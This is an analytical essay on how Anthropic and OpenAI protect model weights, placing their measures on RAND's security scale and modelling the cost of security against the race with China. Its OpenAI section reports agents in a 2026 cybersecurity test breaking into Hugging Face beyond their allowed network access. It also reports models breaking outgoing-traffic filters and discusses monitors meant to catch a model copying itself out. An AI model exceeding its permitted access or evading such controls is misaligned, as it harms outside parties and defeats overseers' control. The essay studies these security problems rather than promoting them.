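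A follow-up letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office says that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The weights were not in the testing company's environment, so the slow detection is only indirect evidence about how well they are protected. But the limits on outgoing data protect the weights only if somebody notices unusual traffic in time.

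Anthropic was also late to discover a gap in the other half of ASL-3, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, from May 2025, when Anthropic declared ASL-3 in force, to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the Risk Report it published in August. The gap did not involve weights, but a similar gap in weight security could also have escaped the company's notice.

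### Where this leaves Anthropic on RAND's scale

Anthropic has not published a RAND level for its security, so placing it on RAND's scale depends on comparing definitions. ASL-2 was aimed at opportunistic attackers, which is close to RAND's SL2. ASL-3 and SL3 both cover organized crime and corporate spies, but RAND also expects an SL3 system to stop an employee with sensitive access, a threat Anthropic excludes from ASL-3. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data resemble a measure RAND lists for SL4, which calls for hardware limits.

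| Text | Standard in force | Closest RAND level, by Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|
| "Machines of Loving Grace", October 2024 | ASL-2 | SL2 |
| Op-ed with Pottinger and DeepSeek essay, January 2025 | ASL-2 | SL2 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | ASL-3 | SL3, except for insiders with access |
| *2028*, May 2026 | ASL-3, with the April effort under way | At least as above |
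| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | ASL-3, with the April effort largely complete | At least as above, possibly with parts of SL4 |

Outside checks only partly support these placements. By May 2025 Anthropic held several standard security certificates that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These show that a company follows recognized procedures, and any careful software company might hold them. Outside experts also audited the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and Anthropic hires specialists to simulate attacks on the company. Anthropic described this work in its ASL-3 report but did not publish the findings.

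The Risk Reports, which Anthropic has promised every three to six months since version 3, are mostly the company's own assessment. The first, from February 2026, is more than 100 pages long and covers weight security in about two pages of an appendix. The second, from August, is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security-focused reading of it, notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi was impressed by how much the company had voluntarily revealed, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

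Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can ask for one sooner. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows the policy's procedures, but the reviewers do not judge whether its security works. After the July incidents, it planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but that review covers Claude's behavior in those tests, not the protection of its weights.

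## How OpenAI has protected its weights

OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about how it protects its weights and which attackers it expects to stop, so part of its record comes from press reports. Its most disruptive security work came in August 2026, when it paused work on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet new security requirements. It designed those requirements mainly to contain its own models, though several would also make weights harder to steal.

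### The 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times revealed this on July 4, 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the story.

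So the hacker took algorithmic secrets, or at least conversations about them, but no weights. Aschenbrenner thinks protecting such secrets is more urgent than protecting weights, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how valuable this material was.

At an all-hands meeting in April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff that a hacker had broken into an internal forum, and they also informed the board, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not notify law enforcement either. Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023* adds that they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Some employees, including Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed the following year, feared that China could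 carry out a similar hack.

The lack of customer data in the breach is a weak reason for silence if the worry is national security, since a rival state would be far more interested in OpenAI's methods. OpenAI's belief that the hacker was a private individual is a better reason, if it was right. But by not going to law enforcement, OpenAI gave up the best chance to have that belief checked by outsiders, and even a private hacker can sell what they find.

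Three weeks after the Times story, Altman published the op-ed asking the government to help companies defend themselves against hackers. The government can't do much about intrusions that companies don't disclose. In Altman's favor, the executives' decision not to disclose OpenAI's intrusion was 15 months old by then, and the company had begun to describe its security in public.

### The 2024 plan for secure infrastructure

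In May 2024, OpenAI proposed six security measures in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It presented them as still needing research and investment, so the post describes a plan rather than protections the company had already built. The Decoder summarizes the proposal in *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

For its most ambitious measure, OpenAI wanted AI chips that prove their identity cryptographically and decrypt the weights themselves, so that the weights stay encrypted until they reach an authorized chip. A computer has to load the weights onto its AI chips to answer a question. If it decrypts them in ordinary memory first, an intruder who controls the machine can copy them, however well the company encrypted the file on disk. RAND lists encryption during use among its SL4 measures.

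Later reports show uneven progress on the six:

| Measure proposed in May 2024 | What later reports show |
|---|---|
| Chips that decrypt the weights themselves | No report that OpenAI has finished this; it encrypts weights in storage and in transit |
| Isolated networks | Partly built by June 2024; OpenAI extended the isolation in 2025 and again in August 2026 |
| Better physical and operational security at data centers | Fingerprint scanners at OpenAI's offices by July 2025 |
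| Audit standards designed for AI | Audits against general security standards |
| AI tools for defenders | Automated attacks on its own network boundaries, under way in August 2026 |
| Resilience and further research | Too broad to check |

Two weak pieces of evidence suggest that the special chips took OpenAI longer than they took some of its competitors. An undated OpenAI job notice, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, sought someone to work with partners on hardware that would meet the company's trusted-computing requirements. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as already running systems of this general kind and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "likely building" them. However, OpenAI might not announce a finished system.

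OpenAI made firmer claims in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a June 2024 post about the supercomputers it uses for research. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists the main security measures. An internal system called AccessManager gives researchers only the access they need, for a limited time. Changes to the infrastructure need approval from more than one person, and unreleased weights have special controls. So OpenAI was already doing some of what Altman called for a month later.

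### What the Preparedness Framework requires

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy for matching its safeguards to what its models can do, much like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised "appropriately tailored" security for any model whose risk it rated high or critical before adding safeguards, so that nobody could copy the model out. The clause doesn't specify which attackers the company has to stop or how.

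OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model could create an unprecedented kind of threat, OpenAI rates it Critical and must have safeguards, including security controls, while developing it, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

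OpenAI decides case by case which safeguards are adequate. Its staff work out how severe harm could occur, choose safeguards against each route and decide how to measure whether they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the resulting report, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI handles security the same way, using its own list of likely attacks. It gives examples of security controls in an appendix that it says is not "a definitive checklist".

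AI Lab Watch's critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the appendix on security for High models as mostly principles and themes, such as "Zero Trust", the practice of trusting no user or machine by default. The commentary calls the lack of a stated level of assurance concerning because readers cannot tell how much protection would be enough.

OpenAI can reasonably defend this flexibility, since lists of controls go out of date and Anthropic also gave them up. But Anthropic's ASL-3 standard states which attackers it covers, so outsiders can at least argue about whether the company meets it. OpenAI's rule is so open that outsiders would find it hard to show a breach.

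The framework also required little extra security during the period when Altman was writing about China. OpenAI has said that its models were only approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, a month after Altman told the Senate that the American lead was small. Until then, the framework's special security conditions applied to none of OpenAI's models. The June 2024 post suggests that OpenAI did more than the framework required. But like Anthropic, it had tied its formal security commitments to the danger of catastrophic harm rather than to a model's value to a rival.

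OpenAI also kept the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. This makes sense for preventing misuse, because if a Chinese company published a model as dangerous as OpenAI's, anyone could download that one instead. It makes less sense for keeping a lead, because OpenAI's own model might still be better.

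### Tighter access after DeepSeek

In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security to protect its intellectual property. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. It also vetted its staff more closely.

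The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a practice called "information tenting", under which employees can work only on projects they have clearance for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. To protect the weights, internal systems stayed offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners and kept some proprietary technology on isolated computers.

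Tenting and scanners protect against spies, dishonest employees and hackers, but would not have stopped the distillation that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson who said the company was "investing heavily" in security, and reports that OpenAI denied responding to any specific breach. The most likely connection between DeepSeek and these measures is that DeepSeek's success showed OpenAI how much Chinese companies wanted to copy its work.

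If the report is right, OpenAI was already tightening security when it sent its March 2025 submission to the White House and when Altman testified in May. Neither the submission nor the testimony made weight security a main point, so the company was doing more to prevent theft in those months than its public statements on China suggested. Tenting is also a form of the compartmentalization that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for algorithmic secrets.

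OpenAI has planned to run its models in more places, and each site that holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. In a security paper for OpenAI for Countries, its program for building AI infrastructure with other governments, OpenAI promises to approve access directly and to review each deployment in advance. It adds that some advanced models may carry risks that make certain sites unsuitable.

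### Pausing work on Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The attack shows that programs inside OpenAI's research systems could reach the internet when they should not have been able to, a weakness that a thief could also use. It does not show that any outsider entered those systems or that any weights left them.

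OpenAI responded by stopping research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it checked each job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, on its newest models intended for release.

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, which was not involved in the July attack. The next day, OpenAI announced stricter controls for its most capable models in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet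 meet the new requirements.

SiliconANGLE took the announcement partly as an effort to stop hackers from stealing Astra. That reading is fair, but OpenAI devoted only six words to protecting weights, in one item of a list. It is also unclear what the new encryption added. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's AI law and the EU's code of practice, OpenAI claims to encrypt unreleased weights in storage and in transit, require several people to approve access, and keep detailed logs.

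OpenAI gave more detail on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had separated risky jobs from the internet and other internal networks, so that a hacker who broke into one job or supporting service would not automatically reach the rest. It had also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of people and programs with permanent high-level access. These changes would help against an outside thief as well as a misbehaving model. The permanent access was evidently an exception to the time-limited access that OpenAI had described for its researchers more than two years earlier.

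The new monitoring system is less useful against thieves. It examines a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions as it works, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The system could catch a model trying to copy itself out of OpenAI's computers. But a hacker with an employee's stolen password could copy the weight file without prompting a model, so OpenAI needs other alarms for such thefts.

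Like Anthropic in the spring, OpenAI gave up some speed for security with these changes. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it covered. Many jobs were still on hold on August 18, and the largest planned training run of its kind did not restart until August 28.

The timing is less impressive. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before it had any Critical model. On August 18, 2026, it was already using a possible Critical model internally but was still describing changes it would make. It also strengthened the protection of Astra's weights only after the tests, when the weights already existed. It did, however, stop the work that fell short, as its framework required.

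### What OpenAI said about Astra's weights

On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. No model had received that rating before, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published the same day, explains the company's safeguards but does not mention model weights or the risk of their theft.

OpenAI discussed two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious customer might use it to attack others, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorized. To guard against misuse, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added automated filters and let only selected testers use its most advanced hacking skills. OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to keep the model from taking unauthorized actions.

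A thief with the weights could avoid nearly all of this, which could make a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report it published on September 3, 2026, describes a program for vetted security professionals. Even for users with that access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of advanced hacking tasks.

OpenAI's own experiments show what a thief would gain by stealing its weights. The company asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, with human experts supervising only for safety. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack on a version that lacked some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. Irregular, an outside security company, found that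 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

In an experiment more directly relevant to weight security, OpenAI built 22 challenges around software inspired by its own internal systems, including programs that filter outgoing network traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one challenge and Astra broke 10, including one of the three traffic filters. Nearly all the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI says other barriers surround this software, so its security does not depend on the software alone. The result still suggests that a thief using a model like Astra would find weak points in the first layer of defense. It also gave OpenAI a list of flaws to fix.

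The system card discusses weights in two places. In describing its internal use of Astra, OpenAI says it has increased security for "checkpoints", the copies of a model's weights saved during training, with encryption and tighter access. In a later two-paragraph section on security controls, OpenAI lists access controls, restrictions on outgoing data, dedicated alarms for attempts to copy weights out, and teams that deal with intrusions, outside threats and insiders. The corresponding section in the card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, from March 2026, took up less than a page.

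OpenAI says it left details out because they might help attackers, and that its Safety Advisory Group saw a fuller internal report. The risk of helping attackers is a legitimate reason to withhold network designs and the exact limits on outgoing data, but a weaker reason to withhold what kind of attacker the defenses should stop. Anthropic has disclosed this about its own defenses without obvious harm.

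Astra's Critical rating under the framework came only from its hacking skills. It stayed below High in AI self-improvement, the category closest to Amodei's and Altman's concerns about the race, though it solved 78% of 41 real debugging problems that had taken OpenAI researchers hours or days. A rival would probably still find such a model useful for its own research.

### OpenAI on RAND's scale

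OpenAI does not give a RAND level for its security in the Astra system card, so any estimate of that level has to rely on the measures that OpenAI and others have described. *Safety and Security Framework*, a METR template for companies writing their own frameworks, sets SL3 as the minimum and calls for stronger security when a model poses greater risks. The template is a useful standard for comparison, but METR did not use it to rate OpenAI.

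Several of OpenAI's measures, including access logs and a program against insider threats, match RAND's examples for SL1 and SL3. OpenAI also restricts outgoing data, but it has not said in its account of Astra whether hardware enforces the limits, as RAND's SL4 example requires. The isolated computers described in the *Financial Times* report resemble an SL5 measure, but the report does not establish that they hold the weights of OpenAI's best models, which customers and researchers use every day.

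The table sets this record beside what Altman and his company were saying at the time.

| Date | What Altman or OpenAI argued | Security on record | What it supports on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Companies and government should defend weights against hackers | Time-limited access; special controls on unreleased weights | Around SL2, with some stronger measures |
| March to May 2025 | The lead over China is small; avoid rules that slow companies | The same, with tighter internal access under way | SL2 and parts of SL3 |
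| September 2026 | Altman agrees to "pace the frontier" | Encrypted checkpoints, stronger isolation, alarms for copying of weights | SL2 and more of SL3; no good evidence for SL4 |

These placements are rough. They probably overrate OpenAI's security because they are based on the company's claims that its controls exist and work, and underrate it because they leave out anything the company has kept secret.

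The public can learn little from outside checks about how well OpenAI protects its weights. OpenAI says its security program is aligned with ISO 27001 and related standards and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. Anthropic cites the same general standards. OpenAI also says independent assessments validate its controls, but the public has only its word for the results. Outside specialists tested Astra's skills in hacking and biology, and four private companies tried to get around its refusals. In the system card, OpenAI does not report that anyone outside the company tried to steal the weights as a test.

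In the 2023 intrusion, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages but did not reach its models. If the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, they ranked near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers. The stronger defenses around the models may have held, or the hacker may never have tried to reach them.

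## Whether racing makes sense when weights can be stolen

Step 4 of the objection is that the companies could have protected their weights better, and that a sincere believer in the race would have accepted the sacrifices this required. Defenders of the race can answer that speed matters more than security, so a country should build quickly even if its rival will steal the results. They can also answer that the companies had less choice than the objection assumes, because they face competitors, because only governments can stop other governments, or because better AI will soon make theft harder.

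### Racing with leaky security

The case for racing anyway is that being level with China is better than being behind it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, the authoritarian countries would carry on. If he is right, an American company that races and has its weights stolen leaves the United States level with China, while stopping would leave it behind.

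Critics answer that if the weights can be stolen, the leader's progress also speeds up its rival. A country that can copy each new American model advances as fast as the United States, however slow its own research is.

A simple example helps separate the two claims. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the United States starts seven months ahead and China moves at 70% of full American speed. The unit of progress is one month of full-speed American work, and today's best American model is at zero. China starts at −7 and makes 16.8 months of progress in the next 24, so it reaches 9.8 on its own. If it then steals the best American weights, it reaches whatever level the United States has reached.

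| | Weights stay secure | China steals the weights in month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| United States at full speed | US 24, China 9.8 (lead of 14.2 months) | Both 24 (no lead) |
| United States 10% slower | US 21.6, China 9.8 (lead of 11.8 months) | Both 21.6 (no lead) |

Defenders of racing are right that stopping would put the United States behind. If it stopped today and China kept up its pace with nobody to follow, China would be 9.8 months ahead after two years, which is worse than any result in the table. But better security requires at most a slower pace. If a theft is certain, full speed gives the United States no larger a lead than the slower pace would, and it leaves China 2.4 months further along. The theft itself matters much more than the pace, since at full speed it gives China 14.2 months of progress that it would not otherwise have made.

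In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi in 1940 not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists then relied on a mistaken measurement of their own and chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project. Secrecy probably did the Americans little harm, while publication would have let the Germans find their mistake. Fermi's result was knowledge rather than a finished product, so the case is more relevant to algorithmic secrets than to weights.

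Racing with weak security makes most sense if the only real alternative is to stop, or to slow down so much that China would pass the United States without stealing anything. It also makes sense if China lacks the chips to use what it steals, because the United States would then pull ahead again. In the earlier example, though, it needed 23 months to regain its old lead. Someone who mainly wants AI's benefits, such as new medicines, might also prefer that both countries reach 24 rather than 21.6.

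The critics have the better case if theft is likely, if China would be well behind without it, and if it is dangerous for both countries to reach very powerful AI with no time for caution. Amodei accepts the third condition, since he wants the lead partly as a buffer for building AI carefully. Racing with weak security therefore makes less sense for him than for someone who only fears falling behind.

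Poor security may lead to something worse than parity. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, points out in her talk *Security* that an intruder could also sabotage a model or its training data. She thinks this becomes much more tempting when two countries are nearly level and AI is doing much of the research. A company that lost even weeks at that point might never catch up. Aschenbrenner adds that Russia, Iran and North Korea also have capable hackers, so the United States could end up level with China and also facing stolen copies in several other countries.

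### How much security is worth buying

A racer who cares about the lead can compare the months that security costs with the months that a theft would cost. Security pays if:

(cut in the chance of theft) × (months of lead a theft would cost) > (slowdown) × (length of the period in months)

If security slows development by 10%, a figure Aschenbrenner uses in his argument but does not present as a measurement, it shortens the lead by 2.4 months over 24 months. A theft early in that period shortens the lead by seven months at every later date. Security is therefore worth the slowdown if it cuts the chance of theft by more than about 34 percentage points (2.4 / 7 ≈ 0.34), for example from 60% to under 26%.

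The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Case | Months of lead given up | Months a theft would cost | Cut in the chance of theft needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower for 24 months, early theft | 2.4 | 7 | 34 points |
| 5% slower for 24 months, early theft | 1.2 | 7 | 17 points |
| 20% slower for 24 months, early theft | 4.8 | 7 | 69 points |
| 30% slower for 24 months, early theft | 7.2 | 7 | Security cannot pay |
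| 10% slower for 24 months, theft in month 24 | 2.4 | 14.2 | At most 17 points |
| 20% slower for the last 6 months only, theft in month 24 | 1.2 | 14.2 | At most 8 points |
| 10% slower for 12 months while AI triples research speed, early theft | 3.6 | 24 | 15 points |
| 10% slower for 24 months, China 2 months behind and equally fast, early theft | 2.4 | 2 | Security cannot pay |

The two month-24 figures are upper limits because a slowdown costs no lead if the theft happens anyway and brings the two countries level.

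The final row is the best case for racing, because a country with a tiny lead has little to lose from a theft and can easily lose its lead by slowing down. Altman told the Senate in 2025 that the American lead was not a huge amount of time, which is an argument for speed but also weakens the case for expensive security. If the lead were six months, which is closer to the 2026 estimates, and China moved equally fast, the security program would have to cut the chance of theft by 40 percentage points.

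Timing matters as much as the size of the slowdown. A company loses less time if it prepares early and imposes the most disruptive measures only when a model becomes worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues follow this idea in their draft standard, but they warn that chip makers need years to develop security features and that a company can't influence their designs after the fact. Aschenbrenner writes that a company that has not prepared must choose, just before the most important models arrive, between pressing ahead and letting China have them or waiting for a crash security program and risking its lead.

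Adding up months may be the wrong method if a late theft decides the outcome. Suppose that China tries to steal a model just as the model becomes able to do AI research, as Aschenbrenner fears, and that whichever country is ahead on that day wins. Then a lead of 11.8 months is as good as one of 14.2, so a 10% slowdown is worth accepting for any reduction in the chance of theft. In the example, the United States could slow down by up to 59% and still be ahead of China after 24 months if there were no theft. If China moved at full American speed, the limit would be 29%. A theft that late might still not decide the outcome, because the United States would have more chips. That would reduce the benefit of security without making the slowdown more harmful.

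Nobody has measured how much any set of defenses would reduce the chance of theft. SL4 should stop most standard state operations, but a state can try repeatedly. If SL4 stopped 90% of such operations and China mounted ten against one company over two years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%, assuming each attempt was independent. If the company would otherwise almost certainly lose its weights, SL4 would cut the risk by about 35 percentage points, barely enough to justify a 10% slowdown. If SL4 stopped 95% of the operations, the cut would be about 60 points.

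A company acting alone would find it harder to justify defenses against a top-priority operation if Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert is right that only something like a government project would make theft unlikely. Suppose the chance of theft starts at 90%. A private effort that lowered it to 60% would cut it by 30 percentage points, just short of what would justify a 10% slowdown. A government project that lowered it to 9% would cut it by 81 points, enough to justify even a 20% slowdown.

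### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

These calculations need an estimate of the slowdown, but published sources mostly describe it without numbers. RAND writes that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the lower levels, and that cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests that much of this conflict would disappear if researchers worked with weights through narrow, copy-resistant software instead of opening the files directly.

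Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them in partnerships like those behind the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He recommends first building small prototypes that would run finished models but not train new ones. His figure covers whole facilities, so it does not isolate the extra cost of making them secure. It is also small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that American companies plan to invest, mostly in AI data centers, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS. The report adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

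Spending money on security probably shortens a country's lead less than slowing its researchers does. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. If a country with a tenfold compute advantage diverted 10% of its compute to security, its advantage would fall to nine to one. By the rule, that is a one-time loss of between half a month and one month of lead. Slowing researchers by 10% would lose 2.4 months over two years, and the loss would keep growing. So a racer should prefer defenses that use money and chips to those that use researchers' time.

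Several SL5 measures would take a lot of that time. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity so much that it would be impractical. She also thinks few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote site, and that the government takes too long to grant security clearances. The draft standard would also restrict how companies train models. Transfers that exceed a weight enclave's outgoing data limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centers. They mention carrying updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative.

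Protecting algorithmic secrets is even more burdensome. At the top security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list possible on-site living quarters in addition to the limits on travel and remote work. They found that experts generally did not dispute either the need for strong security or its high cost, and disagreed mainly about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company. A company could also protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at only level 2, for example. That would spare its researchers the worst restrictions but give weaker protection to the secrets that Aschenbrenner considers most urgent to protect.

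Two things reduce the burden of strict security. First, Thiergart and colleagues expect the main users of SL5 to be companies close to automating AI research. They argue that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from research inside the company rather than from serving customers, so isolating it would lose the company fewer sales. Second, some very secure facilities may already be possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data center design for running finished models that its engineers think companies could build with proven technology. Its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and RAND recommends it for national security work, emergencies and trials.

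### When one company slows down alone

A company that accepts a 10% slowdown while its American competitors do not will be 2.4 months further behind them after two years. That could easily be the difference between having the best model and the third best. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom and thinks market forces will not fix it. He adds that a company bears only part of the harm from a compromised model. For instance, if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in the model to use in wartime, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

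Competition explains well why companies spend too little on security, but it is a weaker defense for a company that says it is building fast because of China. If one of three leading American companies slows down, the other two still produce new models on time, so the company falls behind but the country loses little or no lead. A company could reply that it matters which American firm is in front, and Anthropic does argue that the least careful developers would set the pace, but that argument is about safety, not about staying ahead of China.

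The stronger version of the competition reply is that one company's sacrifice would achieve little, because China could steal from another. Suppose three companies have equally good models, each with a 30% chance of losing its weights over two years. The chance that China gets at least one model is then about 66%. If one company cuts its own risk to 5%, the overall chance falls only to 53%. If all three cut their risk to 5%, it falls to 14%. That is a drop of about 51 points, well above the 34 needed to justify a 10% slowdown.

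| Companies that cut their risk from 30% to 5% | Chance that China gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| One | 53% |
| Two | 37% |
| All three | 14% |

The example assumes that the three thefts are independent and that any one of the models would satisfy the thief. A company with a clearly better model would gain much more by acting alone, because a thief would want that model in particular. When the models are about equally good, though, the country gains most from a rule that binds every leading company. Aschenbrenner describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each company does what is good for itself and all of them end up worse off. An executive in this position who sincerely believes in racing would want the government to impose a common standard, as Amodei did in June 2026.

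### What a company can and cannot do alone

The claim that companies can't stop a state by themselves is strongest at SL5. Thiergart says SL5, unlike SL4 and the levels below it, needs coordination across industry and government. In 2025 she guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on SL4, and that some were much further behind. If she was right, most still had a good deal to do before they needed the government's help.

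A company could adopt many of RAND's SL4 measures without anyone's permission. It could isolate the machines that hold weights, use hardware to limit outgoing data, let its security team refuse to compromise when other departments object, and pay people to try to steal its weights. Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies could easily match the secrecy of quantitative trading firms, which protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

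Other measures need powers that no company has. Employers cannot threaten leakers with prison or investigate staff as thoroughly as the government can, and they cannot see secret intelligence about who is planning to steal from them. Nevo would have the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with secret software flaws and physical break-ins, which commercial testers can't replicate. He also wants the government to help vet staff, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for special screening in a private industry.

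| Measure | Who can provide it |
|---|---|
| Few people with access to weights, through narrow software | A company alone |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | A company alone |
| A security team that can overrule other departments | A company alone |
| Regular attempts to steal its own weights | A company alone |
| New data centers designed for high security | A company, if it plans early |
| Chips that keep weights encrypted while in use | Companies together with chip makers |
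| One standard for all leading companies | Government, or an agreement among the companies |
| Government-grade vetting and criminal penalties for leaks | Government |
| Classified warnings about planned thefts | Government |
| Test attacks with a leading state's methods | Government |
| Threats of retaliation for theft | Government |

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper by security specialists from industry and research, reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects. They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, better sharing of information about threats and incidents second, and joint public and private investment in security sixth. The paper argues for public money for protections that a single company can't justify commercially. Several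 contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from the recommendations. RAND, which employs other contributors, told its independent reviewers about this conflict of interest and asked them to check for bias.

The need for government help therefore excuses a company for not reaching SL5, but not for remaining at SL2 or SL3. It also wouldn't excuse a company that failed to ask for help, though Anthropic and Altman both asked.

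### What Washington has offered and required

Washington had begun to respond by late 2026. In June, Amodei welcomed an executive order by Trump as an incremental step toward a larger government role in AI, though he wanted binding rules that went further. The next month, the government's standards agency, NIST, put RAND's levels on the program of a workshop about AI data center security. Thiergart was to present SL5 as an "overlay", meaning a set of additions to existing security requirements, and a RAND speaker was to discuss SL3, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026). Thiergart and colleagues had based their draft on NIST's catalog of security controls so that organizations already using the catalog could adopt the draft more easily. A workshop is one way for a private proposal to become an official standard, though it imposes no requirements itself.

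The government has also shared some intelligence, but the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI concerned distillation, not weight theft. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed sharing classified threat intelligence with AI companies among the mechanisms to build, which suggests that existing arrangements were inadequate.

One of the clearest requirements is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which obliges large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights from theft. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten called the law the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books and estimated that safety laws of this kind add only about 1% to the cost of training a model. Because the law imposes a duty to disclose, a company can comply by accurately describing weak security. An earlier federal proposal would have gone further in one respect by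 requiring companies to secure models they stored or trained abroad, according to The Cipher Brief.

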